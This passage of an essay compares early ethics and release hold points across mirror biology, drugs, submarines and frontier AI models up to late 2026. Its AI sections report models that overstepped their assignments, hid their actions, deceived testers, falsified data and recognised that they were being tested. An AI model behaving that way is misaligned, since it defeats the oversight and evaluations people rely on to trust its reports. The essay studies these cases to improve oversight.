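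In 2006 the US National Science Foundation funded SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre led from the University of California, Berkeley, which included a programme on "human practices". The anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who led the Berkeley side of this programme, hoped that biologists and social scientists would decide together what problems to work on and how to prepare for dangers, including misuse. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), he and Gaymon Bennett describe colleagues who showed little interest in such a partnership and had few incentives to change.

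The centre's leaders, for their part, complained that Rabinow's group produced theory when they needed practical work on safety and policy. In 2010 Rabinow lost the leadership of the programme to the bioengineer Drew Endy. Both complaints may be fair, since anthropologists and engineers expect different things from research. But whatever the quality of his work, Rabinow was in a weak position. He had early access but no authority, and the people he wanted to challenge controlled his place in the centre. Fisher's visitors had no authority either, but they asked much less of researchers.

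### How scientists came to fear mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Mirror life would consist of organisms built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and estimates of when it will become possible range from 10 to 30 years away.

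In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the NSF. According to Ornes, the idea of mirror bacteria, which might produce long-lasting drugs, delighted them. The NSF awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to make mirror cells. Chemists had briefly warned in 1992 that such organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but nobody had examined the danger thoroughly. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the meeting, recalls that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

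Ethicists attended the 2019 meeting, at the earliest possible stage, and did not stop the idea. An ethicist can ask whether an organism might be dangerous, but answering that question takes someone who knows how bodies fight infection.

The challenge came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder studying catastrophic biological risks, began paying for research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, some of it on mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, who also hoped Esvelt was wrong, consulted ecologists and immunologists. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant.

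In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) with a 299-page technical report. Most of them had doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had hoped to create them. After failing to disprove the risk, they concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerged. Scientists who argue against their own research deserve some extra credence because they have more to lose than to gain. But this group's shared funding is a reason for caution, since Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the scientists founded to continue the work.

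### Judging an organism that does not exist

Unlike the car's worst effects, the danger of a mirror bacterium depends mostly on chemistry and biology that scientists can already study. Adamala and colleagues' argument has four main steps:

1. A mirror bacterium would work just like the ordinary bacterium it copied, as long as its food was also mirror-image or had no handedness.
2. It could find food outside the laboratory. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients without handedness, and these exist in many natural environments and inside animals.
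3. Immune systems would struggle to recognise it, because they detect microbes largely through molecules that fit together by shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally helps trigger an immune response, and they did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
4. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to digest it.

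Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, and the same could happen in many animals and plants. Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule this out.

The third step is the most uncertain. Some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both normal and mirror-image forms, even in dangerous microbes, and immune systems can recognise both. Researchers could use mirror molecules to test more of the immune response without building anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, has proposed such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

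Containment would not solve the problem. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve out of this dependence, and another laboratory could copy the method without the safeguard. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, which would rule out iterative deployment.

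### What funders and governments have done

Building a mirror organism would require large investments, so funders have real control. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they will not pay for research that aims to create one. In October 2025, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China all funded related projects in the past.

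International bodies responded quickly to mirror life, a technology at least a decade away. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found a plausible risk of catastrophe and few benefits beyond scientific curiosity. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. *GCBR Organization Updates* (2026) reports that by July the British government had promised to work on the risks, and that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation had jointly declared that such organisms should never exist.

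These statements and funding decisions do not make it illegal to create a mirror organism. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life. A funder's refusal can stop a university laboratory but not a government that wants a weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with China in particular and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still explaining the basic science to officials who might be new to it.

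### Is early ethics too speculative?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known case against early ethics in *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007). He noticed that writers often begin with a condition, such as "if people could one day connect their brains to computers", and then describe a problem that would follow. Soon they treat the problem as if it were coming and demand action, without having shown that the condition is likely. Nordmann thought this takes ethicists' limited time away from technologies that already affect people. Such speculation can also help promoters, because debating the dangers of a miraculous invention makes it seem real.

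Defenders of early ethics reply that ethicists who ignored everything unproven would always arrive late. Nordmann's argument is strongest when a scenario depends on a long chain of guesses and nobody can say what evidence would count against it. Adamala and colleagues avoid much of this problem. They acknowledge that mirror life is at least a decade away, and they explain each step, several of which are testable. Their main request would also require researchers to give up very little, since hardly anyone now wants to build the organism.

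The argument about scarce attention still has some merit. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of sources of harm to humanity. If he is right, experts could spend their time better elsewhere. But a few dozen scientists working for a couple of years take up little attention, and the 1992 warning shows the danger of giving a risk too little. Almost nobody followed it up for nearly three decades, and governments began paying for the first steps towards the organism.

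### Capture and lost benefits

Critics who work beside scientists may come to share their hopes, or soften their criticism to keep their access. SynBERC and Fisher's visits suggest that embedded critics must choose between asking for small changes and risking exclusion. One reply is that the familiarity is worth the risk, because outsiders would never know which solvent a researcher was about to order. Another is to pay critics from a separate budget and guarantee their right to publish. Esvelt did not depend on the synthetic biologists for money, so they could not have ended his inquiry. However, independent funding does not guarantee balance, because a funder that looks for catastrophes may be quicker to believe in one.

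The remaining objection is that early restrictions sacrifice benefits before anyone knows what those benefits are. The pause before Asilomar seems to have done little harm. It lasted about seven months, and by 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by bacteria. The later rules were more of a burden. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a high-containment laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Its rivals at Genentech used DNA they had made chemically, which the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

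To limit the harm to beneficial research, Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which may lead to drugs. They would prohibit creating mirror organisms, a complete mirror genome, or a complete set of mirror proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that, by most accounts, mirror bacteria lack substantial potential benefits, unlike nuclear technology.

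The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could manufacture mirror drugs more efficiently than chemists can now. Adamala would draw the line there, because she thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, sees a wide gap between the two and doesn't want to lose the medical benefits.

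Suppose a ban on mirror ribosomes would mean giving up drugs worth $20 billion, and that mirror bacteria could cause $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of world economic output. The ban would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that damage by more than 1 in 5,000. Someone who accepts Adamala's view of the path to a living cell will easily think the reduction is larger than that, while someone who agrees with Zhu may think it is much smaller. Nobody can measure a probability that low, and an enormous possible loss can make almost any ban look justified. Experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules would help more than further calculation. Fady would accept mirror ribosomes that work outside cells, provided nobody ever puts one into a living organism or synthetic cell.

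## Hold points and outside testing before release

Critics of mirror life succeeded by persuading the scientists who might have built it. A hold point should stop a project even if its managers are not persuaded. Many developers say they have hold points, but whether these work when a launch is at stake depends on how they are designed.

A project needs written conditions for release before its test results arrive, since managers facing a disappointing result can usually find a reason to accept it. An unclear or unfinished test has to stop the project. The decision should belong to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. Changing the rule late should also be difficult, for instance because it requires a public explanation or the consent of someone with nothing to gain from the launch. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings lacked at least the last two safeguards, because Mulloy,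 who managed the boosters, both imposed it and waived it six times.

### Which way the doubt falls

Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in. In September 1960, the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, found the evidence of safety thin but could not show that the drug was dangerous. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress changed the law that October, and companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval ever since.

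A hypothetical example shows how much the default for unclear results matters. Suppose 100 products reach a release test and 10 of them are dangerous. The test fails five of the dangerous products, passes one and gives an unclear result for four. It passes 63 of the 90 safe products and gives an unclear result for 27.

| Rule | Dangerous products released | Safe products released | Safe products held back |
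|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed unless shown unsafe | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Stop until shown safe | 1 | 63 | 27 |

The stricter rule prevents four dangerous releases and delays 27 safe ones. It is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about seven times the harm of delaying a safe release.

The default also changes what a developer wants from a test. A short, vague test suits the developer if an unclear result lets the launch go ahead, but the developer has a reason to pay for a better test if an unclear result stops the launch.

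### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface. That December the US Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and the systems that let the crew recover from flooding.

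A submarine may not dive to its full depth until the Navy has certified it. Inspectors accept only "objective quality evidence", meaning recorded facts from observations, measurements or tests that another person can verify. They accept a record of a weld inspection, for example, but not an experienced engineer's confidence in the weld. The Navy also divides the decision among three parties. A programme manager manages cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards, and a separate safety office checks the evidence. The manager can choose only among options that the technical authority has approved. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited this arrangement as an example for NASA.

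Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has never lost one with SUBSAFE certification. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 people on board after the Navy had postponed part of her SUBSAFE work, which would have kept her in the shipyard longer. Nobody knows why she sank, so the work might not have saved her.

Luck cannot explain such a record, because at the old loss rate the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years since *Thresher*. But submarines, navigation and training also improved over that time. If those improvements alone had cut the loss rate by 90%, the Navy would have had about a 12% chance of losing none. SUBSAFE therefore probably helped, though it is impossible to tell from the record how much.

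The programme has also missed fraud. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, affecting more than 240 batches of metal. The paperwork looked right, and the Navy's audits did not catch her for three decades. Even a strict hold point depends on somebody occasionally repeating the measurements, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

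An AI developer would find SUBSAFE hard to copy. A submarine hull has to withstand a known pressure, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe. The Navy also bears most of the loss from an accident, because it owns the submarine and employs the crew, and it is under less pressure to hurry because no rival is about to launch first.

### What delay costs

Hold points can also do harm, and economists have studied this most closely in medicine. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and that other countries saw declines too.

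Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied the opposite change, the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on user fees. In 2008 they estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had led to the loss of at most 56,000. This is compatible with Carpenter's finding that approvals just before a deadline turned out worse. More reviewers can make the whole process faster without making it less careful, but a reviewer who runs out of time in the last week can only go faster by being less careful.

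How strict a hold point should be depends on how badly people need the product. A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the chance that would do the least harm overall in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). It was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the conventional limit.

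The same reasoning applies to AI models, but competition can reduce what the public loses from a delay while increasing what the developer loses, and the developer has to decide whether to delay. Suppose a new model is worth $1 billion a month more to its users than the best alternative. Holding it back for a month is worthwhile if that lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, users might lose only $100 million, so a reduction of more than 0.2 points would be enough. But the developer could lose more in the second case, because its customers can switch to the rival.

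### The Astra models

In 2026 OpenAI held back a model, Astra, under rules it had already published. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy from 2023, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model reaches the highest level for hacking, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI put at that level.

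| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, and stopped work on it that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
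| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations |
| Late September | Dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The August decision had two features of a good hold point. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, and it acted before it was sure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and had reached this conclusion only the night before. It treated doubt as a reason to stop, at least for work that lacked the new protections. The slowdown also took resources. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring alone needed computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored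 models used.

The conditions for starting again were much less clear. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, but did not define them in advance. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements for Astra during the pause. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The large run that restarted on 28 August was for later versions of Astra, so this release did not depend on it.

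Part of OpenAI's evidence came from a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI trained the model, designed the test and judged the result. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere.

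Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to the release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders who decide are also responsible for the launch. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that measures the risks, which OpenAI denies.

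### Rewriting the rules during a hold

OpenAI was changing its framework in the same weeks, and with fair reason. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* notes that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Several changes made the rules stricter. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model must now pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it internally. The company most needed a hold point at this stage, because the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face had never been released.

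A company that revises its rules during a hold can still, deliberately or not, choose requirements its product already meets. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the company had done this or had revised the rules because of something it learned. One precaution would be to judge the waiting model by the old rules wherever they are stricter and apply any looser rules only to the next model. That would not have helped where the old rules set no requirement.

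OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but released it anyway because it did better on tests of behaviour. The company promised not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit". The system card did not give the limit, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a later model has crossed it.

The delay to Astra was short, at 27 days from the first announcement, but it still matters because OpenAI had reasons to hurry. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic had also just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and said that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed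 period.

OpenAI also had unusual reasons to pause, because it had just caused a widely reported break-in and several senior safety staff had left. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. The company may also have had good intentions, but the events of August don't show what it would do without the scandal.

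GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a voluntary hold point can work. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, and OpenAI could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions closely enough, took actions beyond its assignment without asking, and hid what it had done. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. This time OpenAI gave up the launch instead of patching the model and releasing it a few weeks later.

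The decision was also a smaller commercial sacrifice than it looks. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI had released two smaller models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, the company had likewise kept an earlier version ready to launch in case the safety tests went badly. The decision would be harder if a model failed its tests when the company had nothing else to sell and a rival was ahead.

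OpenAI had held back a model once before, for a different reason. In July 2025 it postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests. Its head of research, Aidan Clark, explained, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). The company published the weights that August. OpenAI chose to announce all of these holds, and there is no list of the times staff asked for a hold and did not get one.

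### What outside testers need

In early 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for deceptive behaviour. It found so much that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for internal use. Anthropic had found related problems in its own tests, traced them partly to training data that it had left out by mistake, and changed the model before releasing it in May.

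Apollo's advice was useful because it came early, when Anthropic could still retrain the model and could accept the verdict on one version without cancelling the product. But Apollo's published findings cover only that early version, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic for the claim that the fix had worked.

Outside testers need to test a model twice, because the version that the developer can still change may differ from the one that people will use. The first test should leave time for repairs, and the second should cover the final model. Testers also need enough time to design experiments, access to the model's reasoning and to versions without safeguards, and freedom to publish what they find. A developer that withholds any one of these can undo much of the benefit of testing.

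Outsiders had a mixed experience with GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card.

| Tester | What it received or did | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A near-final version, with its reasoning visible for two days | Three days in all, and no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of the model's behaviour and of how easy it is to monitor | Too little time to finish some of the monitoring tests |
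| SecureBio | Versions with and without safeguards, for tests of biological risk | No limit on its time given |
| Irregular, a security company | 226 hacking challenges, of which Astra solved 86 | No limit on its time given |

In Apollo's three days of testing, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider these figures strong evidence either way. At the highest setting, Astra wrote in about half of the samples that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test. More realistic tests would help, but they take longer than three days to build.

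Apollo got a clear result on Claude Opus 4 while Anthropic could still change the model. Its result on Astra, the more dangerous model, was weak and came when Astra was nearly ready to ship. On 7 August, almost four weeks before the launch, OpenAI had promised outside testing. If the testers had started that week, they could have had most of the 20 business days that are appropriate under the European code of practice. They would have had to begin with an earlier version and check the final one afterwards.

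The system card describes Apollo's doubts and the limits of the British institute's testing in some detail. A developer that wanted only endorsements would have left them out. But doubts published on launch day can't delay the launch. For outside testing to do that, the developer would have to treat a tester's report of "not enough time" as a failed test.

### The law in December 2026

No AI model needs government approval before release in the way that a drug needs FDA approval. The four main sets of rules in Europe and the United States differ in who tests a model and what happens if the results are bad.

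| Rules | Who tests | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer and, for companies that signed the code, usually outside evaluators | Before release and afterwards | Nobody in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | It publishes a report by the day of release | Nobody |
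| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer | Much as in California | Nobody |
| US federal framework of June 2026 | The government, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before release | Nobody under the framework, though officials have other means |

The European rules come closest to requiring outside tests. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Few such evaluators exist, so the second exception could matter a good deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

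Signatories also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, but they do not need the office's approval. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers mostly apply after a release, when many people may already depend on the model. Still, a company that expects a recall has a reason to hold the model back.

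SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved in that assessment. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The act does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a very permissive framework could comply by following it.

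The act does make it somewhat harder to change a rule late, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But this requirement applies to the document that the developer publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI issued a separate document for that purpose in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but uses different definitions in places. OpenAI might therefore be able to revise some of the rules that governed Astra without having to publish a justification.

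SB 53 also covers models that are never sold, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 originally went further, and would have barred large developers from releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have been the nearest thing to a hold point in American AI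 law, although developers would still have been the first to judge their own models.

The federal framework is the hardest to describe because the government has published so little of it. An executive order in June 2026 called for voluntary access to leading models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). When officials briefed companies in August, they left open how long a review would take, who would see the models and what would count as a sufficient national risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The Information reported that in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

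In practice the government has been less hesitant. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called this the first such request before a release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the wider launch followed in July.

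These interventions show that officials can stop or delay a release even without a licensing law. The officials do not work for the developer, so they have an independence that OpenAI's framework lacks. But OpenAI at least published a definition of the Critical level. A developer dealing with the federal government does not know in advance which result would stop its model or what would lift the hold, so it cannot prepare the right evidence. Officials could also hold a model for political reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

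In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release. A testing body with published conditions and the legal power to delay a launch would fill the main gap in all four sets of rules. It would also need enough staff to answer quickly, or its backlog would harm companies and their customers, as the FDA's backlog harmed patients when the agency had too few reviewers.
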